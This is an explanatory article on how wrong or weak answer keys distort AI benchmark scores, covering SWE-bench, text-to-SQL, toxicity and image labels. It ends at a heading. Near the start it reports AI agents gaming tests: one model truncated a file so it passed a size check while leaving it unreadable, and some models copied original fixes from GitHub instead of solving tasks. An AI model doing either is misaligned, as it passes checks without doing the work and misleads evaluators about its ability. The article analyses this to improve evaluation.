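The scores for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are for GPT-5.6, while those for DeepSWE cover several models. DeepSWE's builders wrote its tasks and tests from scratch to avoid the weak tests in public software projects. In one task, the tests check that a compressed file is smaller than another file, but not that it opens. One model's solution made the file small enough by cutting off the end, which left it unreadable.

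Deciding what a task requires is still partly a matter of judgement. On DeepSWE and two smaller benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also took tests that had shown one solution to be wrong and ran them on the other solutions to the same task. About half of the solutions rejected this way had passed their individual reviews. Yao and colleagues mainly blame vague task descriptions, which leave it unclear whether a solution had to handle the case being tested.

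Weak tests inflate SWE-bench Verified scores by an estimated 6 to 15 points in most cases, while strict tests may lower them by up to 9. The 9-point figure is probably too high, because some patches that pass loosened tests would fail the stronger tests for other reasons. Weak tests may have the larger effect, but the estimates come from different sets of agents and are too rough to show whether scores are too high or too low overall.

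METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. After METR adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected human fixes, their acceptance rate for AI patches was 24 percentage points below the test score. Not all of this gap is inflation, because many of the rejections were for code quality, such as style that didn't follow the project's standards. The agents also couldn't revise their work after a review, as human programmers usually can.

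### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Scale AI added written requirements to each task to tell models more about what the tests expect. The LessWrong post, published the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, describes it as worse than SWE-bench Verified. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help and found many whose tests barely checked the requested feature.

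In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reached a similar conclusion. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the benchmark.

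The engineers' and agents' reviews differed most over weak tests. For 9.4 percent of all tasks, low test coverage was the engineers' most common complaint, while the agents' review put that share at 4.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken ones will score 70 percent. A score of 80.3 percent must then include at least 10 points from broken tasks. That minimum is about 8 points if the agents' review is right and about 14 if the engineers' review is right.

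Some of those points may not be inflation. A valid patch will normally pass a weak test, and it can pass a strict one if its author guesses the expected name or value, infers it from the surrounding code, or remembers it. By the engineers' count, tasks whose main defect was low coverage can account for at most 9.4 of the 14 points. At least 5 points must then come from tasks with other main defects, mostly ones that make a task harder to pass, and many of the patches that passed those tasks may be correct.

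Some models also copied the answers. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had copied the original fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them, a difference of 114 tasks, or almost 16 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. Better tests wouldn't have prevented this, because the copied fixes were correct.

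### What repairing SWE-Bench Pro did to scores

Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the files that control which tests run and how the grader reads the results. The tasks repaired or discarded, 66 percent of the total, had therefore not necessarily all been giving wrong grades.

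| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading set-up | 228 | 19 | Lowers |
| Tests require something the task doesn't state | 119 | 22 | Lowers |
| Task contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 | Raises |
| Task gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | Raises |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The team usually added the missing requirement to the task instead of loosening the test. When engineers corrected a task after an audit, the correction counted only if a second engineer could write a passing solution from the new text alone. One task asks for a security scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. If the scanner can't read an application's name, the test requires "Sample" for a folder called "Sample.app". The original instructions omitted the need to remove the ending, and no model solved the task.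 After the team added this requirement, all five systems it tried solved the task.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest system in the comparison solved 87.2 percent. So strict tests and unstated requirements no longer lower scores much, at least for the leading models. The benchmark has also become somewhat easier, because the new instructions include details that a programmer might otherwise have had to work out.

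The 99.4 percent may still be inflated, because V2 keeps nearly all the old tests. Yao and colleagues checked at most two solutions per task on the original SWE-Bench Pro and found 219 that passed the tests but were wrong, so at least 110 tasks had tests weak enough to accept a wrong solution. Dan and colleagues listed only 34 tasks as having weak tests. Because Dan and colleagues discarded 89 tasks for all reasons combined, at least 21 tasks with weak tests are probably still in V2 if TestJack's verdicts are right.

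### Stored database queries

SQL is the standard language for getting information out of a database. In a text-to-SQL benchmark, a model reads a question in English and writes an SQL query to answer it. The grader compares the query's result with the result of a query written by the annotators. If the annotators' query is wrong, a correct query usually returns a different result and is marked wrong.

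In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 52.8 percent of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, part of the widely used BIRD benchmark. They also found errors in 62.8 percent of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose stored queries were public. Both figures include questions that were ambiguous or came with a mistaken explanatory note, as well as those with wrong queries. Spider's builders updated their stored queries in October 2025, after the audit.

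To find errors, the researchers used an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3, which examined each stored query by running smaller queries on the database and then wrote a report on any faults. Two of the researchers independently checked every reported error, and the whole team discussed the cases where the two disagreed. In BIRD Mini-Dev, the team confirmed 228 of the agent's 274 reports. They then looked for the same kinds of mistakes in other questions about the same databases, and for BIRD they added errors found by an earlier audit.

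One Spider question asks for a summary of the weather within five kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The database's function for marking a point takes the longitude first, but the annotators entered the latitude first. Their query therefore searches for weather data in northern Ukraine, and a model that enters the coordinates in the correct order is marked wrong.

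Checking against a stored query can also let a faulty query pass. One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The stored query sorts the lap times alphabetically, as text, so an eleven-minute lap would count as faster than a two-minute one. No lap in the data was long enough to expose the mistake, so a model that made the same mistake would still get the point. Jin and Zhu rewrote the query and added an eleven-minute lap to the database, and they made similar additions for five other questions.

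### Sixteen agents under a corrected key

Jin and Zhu checked a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed changes, and ran 16 text-to-SQL agents on both versions of the sample. Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7 to +31 percent. The agent CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL moved from 14th place to fifth. GSR improved slightly but dropped from fourth to 13th because most of the others improved more.

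On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of an agent's answers from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. The old key had therefore lowered the average agent's score by about 8 points, even though it also marked many wrong answers as right. Part of the change comes from clearer questions, because Jin and Zhu reworded 19 of them and the agents answered again.

The SQL keyword "DISTINCT" explains some of the difference between agents. It makes a count include each item only once, even if the item appears in several rows. The annotators had left it out of five stored queries that needed it. CHESS included it and was marked wrong on all five questions. SFT CodeS-15B, the agent whose score fell most, left it out on two of the same questions and was marked right. Correcting the queries gave CHESS five points and took two from SFT CodeS-15B.

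With only 100 questions, a score of 70 percent has a sampling error of about nine points either way, so the agents' exact ranks are uncertain. But the small sample alone doesn't explain why the ranking changed so much after the corrections. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set of 1,534 questions, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample.

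## Labels on which people disagree

Jin and Zhu could repair a faulty database query because the question had a right answer that anyone who knew the database could check. Nobody can check in the same way whether a comment is toxic or a reply is ironic. Benchmarks for these tasks usually store the majority's answer, so a comment that three of five people find toxic gets the same label as one that all five find toxic. Whether this inflates scores depends on why people disagree and what the score is meant to measure.

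### Disagreement that survives a second look

Some disagreement disappears when people check their work. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in conversations, reviewed the cases where their answers differed. Their original answers matched exactly on 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted differing answers as agreement when they were equally correct, agreement was at least 72 percent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different readings of a comment, and the annotators usually accepted each other's readings as valid.

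People also disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset meant to separate mistakes from real differences in judgment. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, then judged whether every label and explanation was valid. For one pair, they had to decide whether "yeah i can believe that" implies "I agree with what you said." Two annotators chose yes and two thought the first sentence left the matter open, and both answers are easy to defend.

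Expertise and clear definitions don't always produce agreement. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study in which researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) cite a study in which moderators of the same Reddit forum disagreed on 29 percent of removed posts. Phan and colleagues, defending Humanity's Last Exam, argued that physicians also often disagree about complex cases.

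Better instructions can still settle some cases. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which give too little context to show what a speaker meant, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". A benchmark builder can add context to the first kind and define the concept in the second. But *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that efforts to minimise disagreement oversimplify the problem, because some disagreement comes from the annotators themselves.

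Three Muslim immigrants in Britain and three other people all labelled the same 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) report in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* that whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate and the others didn't. If these disagreements were careless mistakes, they would have gone in both directions.

### The case for inflation

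The argument that majority labels inflate scores has three premises:

1. A majority label hides the people who disagreed.
2. The score gives full credit for matching the majority and none for matching the minority.
3. The people who use a model, or live with its decisions, are individuals with views of their own.

If all three hold, the score overstates how often those people would agree with the model.

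Suppose five people rate each of 100 comments. They are unanimous on 60 and split three to two on the other 40. A model that always matches the majority scores 100 percent. But it agrees with only three of the five raters on each of those 40, so it agrees with the average rater 84 percent of the time (60 + 40 × 0.6). No model that gives a single answer per comment can do better, since any other answer would match fewer raters.

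Some real datasets look much like this. In one set of about 10,000 tweets from the 2023 paper, the annotators all agreed on 42 percent, split four to one on almost 30 percent, and split three to two on almost 30 percent. A model that always matched the majority would agree with the average annotator about 83 percent of the time. But the dataset's builders had chosen tweets likely to cause disagreement. In the same paper, annotators who judged whether users were abusive in conversations with chatbots agreed fully on 86 percent of the items.

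Even the 84 percent may be too high for people outside the panel. If a population is evenly split on a comment, any five people from it will still have a majority view, held on average by 69 percent of the five. A model that matches this view agrees with 69 percent of the panel on average, but with only half the population.

### How small panels lower a score

A panel can also give the wrong majority. Suppose 55 percent of a population finds a comment toxic and 45 percent doesn't. The probability that at least two of three randomly chosen people come from the minority is:

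3 × 0.45² × 0.55 + 0.45³ = 0.425

So the panel's majority differs from the population's majority 42.5 percent of the time. On comments like this one, a model that always gave the population's majority view would score 57.5 percent. With five raters, the two majorities would still differ 41 percent of the time, and with 101 raters, about 16 percent.

The 57.5 percent score greatly understates how well the model predicts majority opinion, which it does perfectly. It slightly overstates the share of people who agree with the model, which is 55 percent. Adding raters pushes the score towards 100 percent, which makes it a better measure of how well the model predicts the majority. But it then overstates agreement by more, because the share of people who agree stays at 55 percent.

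### The disagreement deconvolution

Some labels differ because people contradict themselves, not because they disagree with each other. Gordon and colleagues developed the *disagreement deconvolution* to remove this inconsistency before grading a model. It relies on each person's *primary label*, the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

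For questions with two possible answers, the method works as follows:

1. Find out how often people contradict themselves. If someone departs from their primary label with probability p, two labels from that person for the same item will differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p). Many datasets contain repeated questions as attention checks, so researchers can measure r and solve for p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
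2. Estimate how many people really hold each view. The adjusted share is (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p), and a negative result counts as zero.
3. Draw labels at random from the adjusted shares, ideally at least ten per item, to make a new test set.
4. Grade the model's single answer against each of those labels, using any ordinary measure.

The main test used 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, each rated for toxicity by four to ten people. The data included 100,696 repeated ratings, too few to estimate p for each comment, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by how evenly the raters had divided. In the group covering a six-to-four split, people contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, which makes p 17.6 percent.

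Suppose six of ten raters call a comment toxic. The adjusted share is (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65 percent. This share reproduces the observed 60 percent. If 65.4 percent of people find the comment toxic and 82.4 percent of them say so, that gives 54 percent, and another 6 percent comes from people who don't find it toxic but label it toxic by mistake. The adjustment reduces the minority from an observed 40 percent to an estimated 35 percent. When the observed minority is smaller than p (here 17.6 percent), the method estimates it as zero and returns the ordinary majority label.

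### What the toxicity result means

Gordon and colleagues report their main result as ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic item a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

According to the paper's summary, the correction lowers performance on the toxicity task from 0.95 to 0.73, but these figures belong to different classifiers. The 0.95 is the ordinary score of the best published model, while the 0.73 is the adjusted score of an imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority label and has an ordinary score of 1. When the correction was applied to the same model, a real one built on a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition, the score fell from 0.973 to 0.726, a slightly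 larger drop than the one in the summary.

For an oracle that answers only yes or no, AUC is the average of the share of toxic judgements it matches and the share of non-toxic judgements it matches. This oracle had an AUC of 0.73 and matched 49.4 percent of the toxic judgements, so it must have matched about 97 percent of the non-toxic ones. If one judgement in ten is "toxic", it agrees with about 93 percent of all judgements, so an AUC of 0.73 doesn't mean that 73 percent of people agree with the classifier.

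The disagreement is concentrated among the toxic judgements, more than half of which were outvoted. An earlier study of 24,000 tweets, which Gordon and colleagues cite, found the same pattern. Its annotators had an overall agreement score of 92 percent, but a majority called only 5 percent of the tweets hate speech, and the annotators unanimously called only 1.3 percent hate speech.

The oracle's adjusted scores are the highest possible only for classifiers that give a single answer, although Gordon and colleagues describe them as the limit for any classifier. AUC also depends on how well a classifier ranks comments, so an oracle that ranked them by the share of people who found them toxic would score above 0.734. The real model's 0.726 is therefore further from the limit than it looks.

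The method lowers scores much less on tasks where most people agree. The table shows the oracle's accuracy on four other datasets. The oracle would score 100 percent on all four against majority labels.

| Task | Against all the raw labels | After removing inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of climate articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in CIFAR-10 photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |
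| Word senses | 98.7% | 99.7% |

For the climate articles, much of the apparent disagreement was inconsistency, but this estimate is less secure because the dataset has only 50 articles and no repeated ratings. Gordon and colleagues therefore trained a program, similar to those that recommend films, to predict each person's labels, and used its error rate as p. On the Jigsaw comments, this approach gave the oracle a higher AUC of 0.806.

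They could check the method on 2,662 cases where one person had rated the same comment at least three times, which gives a good idea of that person's primary label. The deconvolution moved the oracle's accuracy 27 percent of the way towards its value on those primary labels, and its AUC 36 percent of the way. Most of the gap remained, so the adjusted scores probably still count some slips as real dissent.

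### Scoring against the spread of opinion

Another approach is to compare the model's probabilities with a soft label. The Learning with Disagreements tasks, a series of competitions known as LeWiDi, have done this since 2021. The 2023 edition mainly used cross-entropy:

Cross-entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose answer i, and qᵢ is the probability the model assigned to that answer. Lower scores are better, but even a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on an item where people split 60 to 40, compared with 0 on a unanimous item. A high average may therefore just mean that people disagreed about many of the answers in the dataset.

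The organisers dropped cross-entropy in the 2025 edition because earlier research had found that it behaves counterintuitively. For yes-or-no answers, they used the *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the differences between the two distributions. If people split 60 to 40 and the model predicts 80 to 20, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A perfect prediction always scores 0. For ratings on a scale, such as how sarcastic a reply is, they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If everybody chose 6, predicting a 5 gives a smaller distance than predicting a 1.

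One of the 2025 tasks was to predict what share of people would find a reply on Twitter or Reddit ironic. The best system had an average distance of 0.422, meaning it misjudged the share by about 21 percentage points. Always predicting the most common distribution gave 0.518, or about 26 points. Soft labels from small panels make good systems look worse than they are, and each reply had only about five raters. If 60 percent of a population found a reply ironic, a system that predicted 60 percent would still miss the share among five raters by about 17 points on average.

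Teams could also try to predict each annotator's own label. On the irony data, the best system was wrong 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for always giving the most frequent label. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the task didn't measure how well a system would predict the views of new users.

Gordon and colleagues point out a more basic limitation of soft labels, which measure only how well a model predicts disagreement. A website has to either remove a comment or leave it up, so even if a model predicts the split of opinion perfectly and gets a perfect soft-label score, 40 percent of people might still object to the decision. The deconvolution instead estimates how many people would accept the model's answer.

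### When one person would accept two answers

Both approaches assume that each rater has one answer in mind, but a rater who calls a comment toxic may think that "not toxic" is also reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* and study its effect on language models that judge other models' outputs. Researchers usually validate these judges by counting how often their ratings match people's.

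Suppose 70 of 100 comments have one reasonable label, and either label would be reasonable for the other 30. When people have to choose, they call all 30 borderline comments "not toxic". Judge A labels the 70 clear comments correctly but calls the borderline ones toxic, so it agrees with people 70 percent of the time. Judge B gets ten of the clear comments wrong but calls the borderline ones "not toxic", so it agrees 90 percent of the time. B looks much better, although A never gave a label that people would have considered unreasonable.

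Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, and call the marked answers a *response set*. They tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected by the usual method, in which raters must pick one answer, sometimes performed as much as 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets.

An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), suggests a simpler remedy of adding a "maybe" option. In simulations, one rating per item with that option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. The simulations also showed that decisions to allow or remove an output based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population on 30 percent of items.

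The earlier version also includes an example from Civil Comments, a set of online comments with toxicity ratings. The available data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so nobody knows how many of the people who gave it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 makes the same decisions as people on 61 percent of the comments, and Mistral Small on only 6 percent. If 40 percent would have, Claude's figure falls to 42 percent and Mistral's rises to 100 percent.

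The reversal happens because a comment is removed if at least half of the raters accept "toxic" as a label. If 40 percent of those who didn't choose "toxic" would also accept it, a comment reaches that cut-off once a sixth of raters choose it. The ranking of the two judges therefore depends on this percentage, which nobody measured.

### When the majority is the right target

The case for inflation depends on treating a score as a measure of how many individuals would agree with a model, which isn't always its purpose. A website might, for example, have a rule to remove whatever most of its users find toxic. A model that always predicts the majority view applies this rule perfectly, and users who object to its decisions are objecting to the rule. If the website has a detailed written policy instead, the right answer is whatever a careful reader of the policy would decide, and a crowd's opinion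 may be irrelevant.

A score of 100 percent is not inflated in either case. A score becomes misleading when someone presents it as evidence that users will be happy with the results, as a company might when it calls a toxicity filter 95 percent accurate.

Choosing a simple majority is still a policy decision. Guerdan and colleagues make this point about the cut-off, which the creators of Civil Comments set at half of the raters. A website that wants to protect the targets of abuse might act when a third of raters object, which would reverse many three-to-two decisions.

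A majority label can be arbitrary, as the Brexit tweets show. Three immigrants and three other people rated the tweets, so the vote was tied when the two groups disagreed completely, and the organisers of the 2023 task broke ties at random. On tweets that all three immigrants found hateful and none of the other raters did, the reference answer is therefore random, and any model's expected score is 50 percent.

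The deconvolution also has this problem. It gives each annotator one vote, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this disadvantages minorities, since the easiest way to raise an adjusted score is to match the largest group's labels. It also assumes that the annotators resemble the people who will use the model. Raters from groups targeted by abuse often perceive more of it. *Modeling subjectivity* cites a study in which African American and LGBTQ raters found the comments in Civil Comments more toxic than other raters did.

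### Agreement between people is not a ceiling

A model can score higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other, although researchers often treat that rate as the maximum. In the example of 100 comments, two randomly chosen raters agree on all 60 unanimous comments and on 40 percent of the contested ones, or 76 percent overall. A model can exceed that rate without any information that the raters lack. If it always matches the majority, it agrees with the average rater 84 percent of the time and with the majority label 100 percent of the time.

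When the disagreement comes from mistakes, the difference can be larger. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and each rater independently gets it right 80 percent of the time. Two raters then agree 68 percent of the time, because they are either both right (64 percent) or both wrong (4 percent). A model that is always right agrees with a single rater 80 percent of the time and with the majority of five raters 94 percent of the time, because three or more of the five are rarely wrong on the same question.

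Disagreement among raters limits some scores. In this example, a model that gives a single answer per item can agree with the five raters at most 84 percent of the time. That limit depends on the size of the majority on each item, and it is usually higher than the agreement between pairs of raters. If a model scores 76 percent against the majority labels, its other 24 answers are mistakes by that standard, even where the raters disagreed.

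### When the disagreement is mostly error

Some tasks that seem to require judgement have answers that a careful reader can check. One is judging *factual consistency*, or whether a text, such as a summary, makes only claims that its source supports. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) re-examined four factual-consistency datasets and a fifth in which people had rated the quality of summaries on a scale. They used a group of language models to flag labels that might be wrong, and compared labelling by experts, crowd workers and models.

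They found a substantial number of wrong labels, and correcting them raised the models' reported performance significantly. Many of the models' supposed mistakes were labeling errors, which would have remained if the labels had been treated as legitimate differences of opinion. The method may partly explain the size of the rise, because models that flag labels they disagree with will mostly find the ones that had lowered their scores.

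For other benchmarks, nobody has worked out how much of the disagreement is error. In VQA v2, the set of questions about pictures, the official answer is the most common of ten people's answers. Of these official answers, 19 percent are disputed, meaning that fewer than half of the ten people gave them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that the disputed share is typically 44 percent among questions that one vision-language model misses, 59 percent among those that three miss and 66 percent among those that all six miss.

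All six models missed the same 13.4 percent of the questions. Combining these figures shows that these shared misses include nearly half of the disputed questions but only about 6 percent of the others. Some of the official answers may be wrong, and in other cases people may have given the same answer in different words, such as "sofa" and "couch". Either way, a model can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

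VQA v2's own scoring rule is more forgiving and fails a model only if fewer than three of the ten people gave its answer. Under this rule, the disputed share of the questions that all six models failed rose to 77 percent, presumably because the remaining questions were those where people's answers varied most. If a builder used the single official answer and kept only the questions that all six models missed, most people would also fail about two thirds of the resulting test.

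## Whether a corrected score can be trusted

A corrected score compares a model's answers with a second set of labels, and the people and programs that produce those labels also make mistakes. The score also depends on which items they check, whether they still accept the old labels, and whose suggestions they look at while they work. These choices can affect the score as much as the original errors.

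### Checking only the disagreements

Suppose a model's answers match the key on 900 of 1,000 items. Reviewing every item would be a lot of work, so a team reviews only the 100 mismatches. It finds that the model was right and the key wrong on 40 of them, and reports a corrected score of 94 percent. But on 10 of the 900 matches, which the team didn't review, the model gave the same wrong answer as the key. The true score is 93 percent.

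Reviewing only the answers that differ from the key can raise a score but not lower it, because those answers had earned no points. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the model matches a share m of those wrong labels, the corrected score will be too high by e × m, even if the reviewers make no mistakes. The excess is largest for models that have learned the key's mistakes.

If the team writes its 40 corrections into the key, comparisons with other models also become less fair. A rival model benefits only where it is also right on those items, and wrong labels that lowered the rival's score but not the first model's stay in place.

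Medical researchers call this shortcut discrepant analysis. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, and use a third test only on the patients or samples where the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that the method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* finds that the bias usually makes the new test look better than it is. The FDA, the US regulator, gives the practice special attention among the common mistakes it describes in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

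Researchers can still investigate disagreements without changing the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, reports what retesting found in samples with conflicting results, but calculates the test's accuracy from the original results.

Another remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements as well, an approach that *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits to Meier (1998). Suppose the team in the example also reviews 270 of the 900 matches and finds three shared errors. That suggests about 10 errors among all 900 and lowers the estimate to 93 percent. Because the sample contains only three errors, the 95 percent interval still runs from about 91 to 94 percent.

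Disagreements are more useful for comparing two models. When both give the same answer, any correction changes both scores equally, so only the items on which they differ affect the gap between their scores. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* applies this kind of design to an old and an updated diagnostic model. Reviewers judged 307 of 4,302 episodes. The updated model's estimated specificity, the share of negative cases it correctly calls negative, was 87.5 percent. A separate validation gave 88.9 percent, with a narrower margin of error.

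### Lenient and strict scores

Lenient scoring has the same one-sidedness built into its grading rule, since it adds answers to the key without removing any. *Hard or Mislabeled?* shows how much this can matter. About half of the images in ImageNet-Hard come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could rescore them with ReImageNet's labels. These are the results for the best of 103 classifiers:

| Scoring rule | Images | Original answers | Corrected answers |
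|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5,464 | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Strict | 4,767 | 64.3% | 65.3% |

The strict comparison leaves out 697 images in which ReImageNet's annotators found nothing from any ImageNet class. On the remaining images, the classifier got credit for 26 percent of the answers that were wrong under the old key, which raised its score by about 9 points. It also lost credit for 13 percent of the answers that were right under the old key, because the annotators had found no such object in the picture. This lowered its score by about 8 points, but lenient scoring counts only the gains.

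Lenient scoring also gives credit for matching the old answers on the 697 images with no valid class. The classifier did so on 50.8 percent of them, which adds more than 6 points to its lenient score. Altogether, about 13.5 of the 70.5 points come from old answers that ReImageNet's annotators rejected.

The two rules can be compared fairly only on the same images. An earlier version of Guo's analysis compared the strict score on 4,767 images with the original score on all 5,464, and found a gain of 2.7 points. About 1.7 of those points came from dropping images on which the classifier did badly. On the same images, the gain is 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.2, so the strict result is compatible with no change.

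The strict score may be too low. If the annotators overlooked an object that the old label names correctly, strict scoring marks a correct answer wrong. Lenient scoring prevents that, but it also gives credit for some wrong answers. On the 4,767 images, lenient scoring would give about 73.5 percent, roughly 8 points higher than strict scoring. Which score is more accurate depends on how often the annotators were right to reject an old label.

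### Two relabellings of the same photographs

ImageNet's two full relabellings offer a rare check on this. On 14 percent of the images, the ReaL labels of 2020 and ReImageNet's labels disagree about whether the original label is right. *Hard or Mislabeled?* gives the counts for the 48,912 images on which ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision:

| Original label | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong under both relabellings | 3,008 |
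| Wrong under ReImageNet only | 2,402 |
| Wrong under ReaL only | 4,448 |
| Right under both | 39,054 |

ReImageNet rejects 5,410 of the original labels, and ReaL accepts 44 percent of those. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86 percent of images. Because both accept most of the labels, they would still have agreed on 77 percent if each had rejected as many labels as it did but chosen them at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is only 0.39.

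Some of the disagreement comes from different labelling rules. ReaL's raters judged only classes that models had proposed, while ReImageNet's annotators labelled whatever they noticed. So one team might count a small background object and the other might not, without either making a mistake. Nobody has worked out how many of the 6,850 disputed images are due to different rules and how many are due to errors.

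Relabelling can also fix one defect and leave another. Penquitt and colleagues at least halved the share of missing objects in most of their detection benchmarks, but found no improvement in the class labels. They estimate that 3.9 percent of the old boxes on COCO have a seriously wrong class, against 4.4 percent of the new ones. On Pascal VOC the figures are 1.4 and 3.0 percent. These differences are within the margin of error, so the new class labels may be no worse than the old ones.

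### Reviewers who see a suggested answer

People tend to accept a proposed label, particularly when they are unsure. Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators each object with a proposed class, and the annotators could confirm it or choose another. To measure the effect of the proposals, the team also collected labels for a small set of objects without showing one, and compared the share of votes the proposed class received with and without the proposal.

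| Objects | Extra votes for the proposed class | After statistical correction |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | +16.8 points | +7.2 points |
| Pascal VOC | +7.0 | +3.2 |
| Cityscapes | +6.1 | +5.5 |
| COCO, animals | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| KITTI | −1.8 | −1.5 |

The effect of proposing a label was strong for kitchen items and absent on KITTI. It can determine whether an object enters the answer key. If 65 percent of people would call something a bowl unprompted, an average shift for kitchen items would raise that to about 82 percent when the task proposes "bowl", which is above the 80 percent cut-off the team used to score detectors. The correction removes more than half of the shift for kitchen items, but very little of it for Cityscapes.

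ImageNet's original workers were only asked to confirm a proposed label, so this kind of bias may have helped cause the errors that later teams tried to fix. Reviewers who see the old label while checking it could be biased in the same way and leave errors in place.

### Models as auditors

For images that nobody had relabelled, Guo used two models as judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Guo gave each judge the image, the accepted labels and up to four alternatives suggested by image classifiers, with a dictionary definition for each label and alternative. An image counted as mislabelled only if both judges rejected the label. Guo first tested the judges on ImageNet images that people had relabelled, and later had one person label a sample of ImageNet-A without seeing any model's output.

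| Images | Labels that people judged wrong | Share of those that the judges found | Share of the judges' flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random | 11% | 47% | 68% |
| ImageNet, missed by eight classifiers | 51% | 66% | 83% |
| ImageNet, selected by ImageNet-Hard's rule | 49% | 72% | 90% |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | 32% | 40% | 76% |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 7% | 33% |

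The judges found between 40 and 72 percent of the wrong labels on ImageNet's images, but only 1 of the 14 that the annotator found in the ImageNet-A sample. Because 14 is a small number, the real rate could be as high as about a third, but that would still be below the rate in every other row.

An auditor can normally allow for missed errors by measuring the judges' error rates on a set with known answers. On ImageNet-A, this adjustment would have made the estimate worse. The judges flagged 4.0 percent of 600 images, and adjusting that figure with their error rates on ImageNet gives an estimate between 0 and 3 percent, so ImageNet-A would have looked almost free of errors. Judges' error rates measured on one set of images may not hold for another, even when the classes are the same.

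When a correction misses errors, it also hides their full effect on scores. When Guo added the judges' suggested classes to ImageNet-A's answer key, the best classifier's score rose only from 91.5 to 91.9 percent. That small change is weak evidence that the old score was accurate, because the judges had missed nearly all of the errors that a person could see.

### When a tested model helps to write the key

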